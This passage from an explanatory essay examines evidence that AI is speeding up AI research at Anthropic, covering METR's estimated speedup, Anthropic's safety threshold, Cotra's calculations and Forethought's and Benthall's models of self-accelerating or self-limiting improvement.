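METR's independence also has limits. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, but that AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic refused a small number of its requests for data. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary that quotes METR at length, adds that two Anthropic researchers did much of the analysis and data collection with the team. However, METR had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it was not trying to confirm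 an existing belief.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for what it calls dramatically accelerated progress, which Cotra (2026) summarises in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the research, and the increase must plausibly be due to AI rather than to more hardware or other inputs.

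Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup at "less than a factor of 2". METR calculated 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. In September, Anthropic still found no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. This is the main counter-evidence from inside the company, but it doesn't conflict much with METR's estimate, because 1.97 is short of a doubling and failing to attribute an increase to AI doesn't show that something else caused it. The September finding also came before the newest data. According to thezvi, adding Anthropic's latest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

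In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. In a filing for its stock-market launch in early November, Anthropic stated that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

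A single doubling makes *r* twice as large, but the intelligence explosion that Good described would need *r* to keep rising because of the improvements already made.

### What it takes to double the pace

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, calculates how much AI must have helped researchers if it doubled Anthropic's pace. Two things make models more capable, larger training runs and better methods, and she treats their effects as multiplying each other. Their growth rates therefore add up. If each used to supply half of the growth, and only methods have sped up, methods must now be improving three times as fast:

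$$\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3 = 2$$

Finding better methods takes experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use computing power that the company could spend on something else. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

$$\text{research speed} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour}\times\text{experiment compute}}$$

The researchers would have to do nine times as much work to find methods three times as fast with the same computing power. She allows for uncertainty and gets a range of four to nine times. But the easiest improvements also run out sooner when research goes faster, so she raises her estimate for the present to about ten times.

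Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. The agreement is fairly weak evidence for either figure, because her assumptions could give a much higher or lower number and the staff's figure comes from informal polls. Her calculation is more useful for showing that even a tenfold increase in what researchers can do may only double the speed of progress if they have to wait for experiments.

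### When improvement speeds itself up

The research organisation Forethought has studied what would happen if AI did all the research and nobody added any hardware. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson consider *software efficiency*, the amount of useful AI work a given set of computers can do. If software efficiency doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers, who then look for the next improvement.

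Better software speeds up research, but each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates if software efficiency more than doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and slows down if efficiency less than doubles.

Suppose the first doubling of research effort takes 12 months and triples software efficiency. The next doubling requires twice as much work, but the AI researchers now work three times as fast, so it takes two-thirds as long, or eight months. If efficiency had grown by only 50%, the next doubling would have taken a third longer than the first, or 16 months.

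| Doubling of research effort | Efficiency triples each time | Efficiency grows by half each time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8 months | 16 months |
| Third | 5.3 months | 21 months |
| Fourth | 3.6 months | 28 months |
| First ten together | 35 months | 50 years |

Ten doublings in the second case make the software about 58 times as efficient. In the first case, the same gain takes 28 months. The times in the first column add up to no more than 36 months, by which point efficiency in the model would be infinite, so the trend can't continue forever. Long before then, the software would reach physical limits or the returns to research would fall.

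Nobody knows which column is closer to the truth. In another Forethought paper from 2025, Davidson and Tom Houlden assumed that one doubling of effort brings between 0.4 and 3.6 doublings of efficiency, with a middle estimate of 1.2. The two cases in the table correspond to about 1.6 and 0.6, both well within that range. They thought there was about a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. Their result depends heavily on the assumed range, which they had to estimate from the history of human research.

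Limited computing power for experiments could make progress slow down instead of accelerate. If Cotra's square-root relationship applies and the hardware is fixed, tripling the number of AI researchers makes research only about 1.7 times as fast. The second doubling of effort in the table's first column would then take almost 14 months instead of eight. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of effort more than quadrupled software efficiency.

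Better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, which would relax this limit. The size of this effect depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models. If a method has to work on the largest model before anyone can trust it, testing takes more computing power as models grow, a problem Shi and colleagues already faced. METR found no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or ideas would stop further progress at Anthropic within 12 months. But its view of these limits changed several times as it saw more data, and Anthropic redacted much of the analysis.

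### Whether intelligence gets harder to improve

Sebastian Benthall, a researcher on information and society, argued in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) that a program could not become superintelligent just by rewriting itself. He started from a formula by Nick Bostrom, in which intelligence *I* improves at a rate equal to the effort that goes into improving it, divided by *recalcitrance*, or how hard it is to improve. If the program supplies the effort itself, and supplies more of it as it becomes more intelligent, then

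$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \frac{cI}{R(I)}$$

where *c* is a constant and *R* is the recalcitrance. If *R* stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. If *R* rises in proportion to *I*, the two cancel out and intelligence grows at a steady rate. If *R* rises faster than that, each gain takes longer than the one before. The steady case is the same as a Forethought model in which each doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by only about 1.4.

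Benthall expected recalcitrance, the difficulty of further improvement, to rise. Pursuing almost any goal requires prediction, and a program's predictions depend on its starting assumptions, data, computing power and method of reasoning. A program can improve its method by rewriting itself, but it can't get new data that way. Once the method extracts nearly everything useful from the data, further rewriting achieves very little. He concluded that policymakers should worry less about self-modifying programs and more about who controls data and computing resources.

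This argument applies Mahoney's point about closed programs to prediction. It is sound, but Benthall doesn't show where the limit lies. People learn to speak from far fewer words than a language model reads in training, so human-level ability doesn't seem to require more data than these models already have (although people also start with assumptions that evolution supplied). AI companies also aren't closed systems, because they buy more hardware, collect new data and let their models run programs, which produces results that nobody had before.

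Anthropic's record is still too short to choose between these models. If improvements were making further improvements faster, the line on METR's chart should keep getting steeper, even if hardware grew at the same rate as before. On nostalgebraist's reading of the public scores, each company's line bent once and has been roughly straight since. METR thinks the pace may still be increasing and can't rule out much faster progress within six months. With only one year of models, a curve is also hard to distinguish from a straight line. People still choose the research directions, and McCandlish summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.
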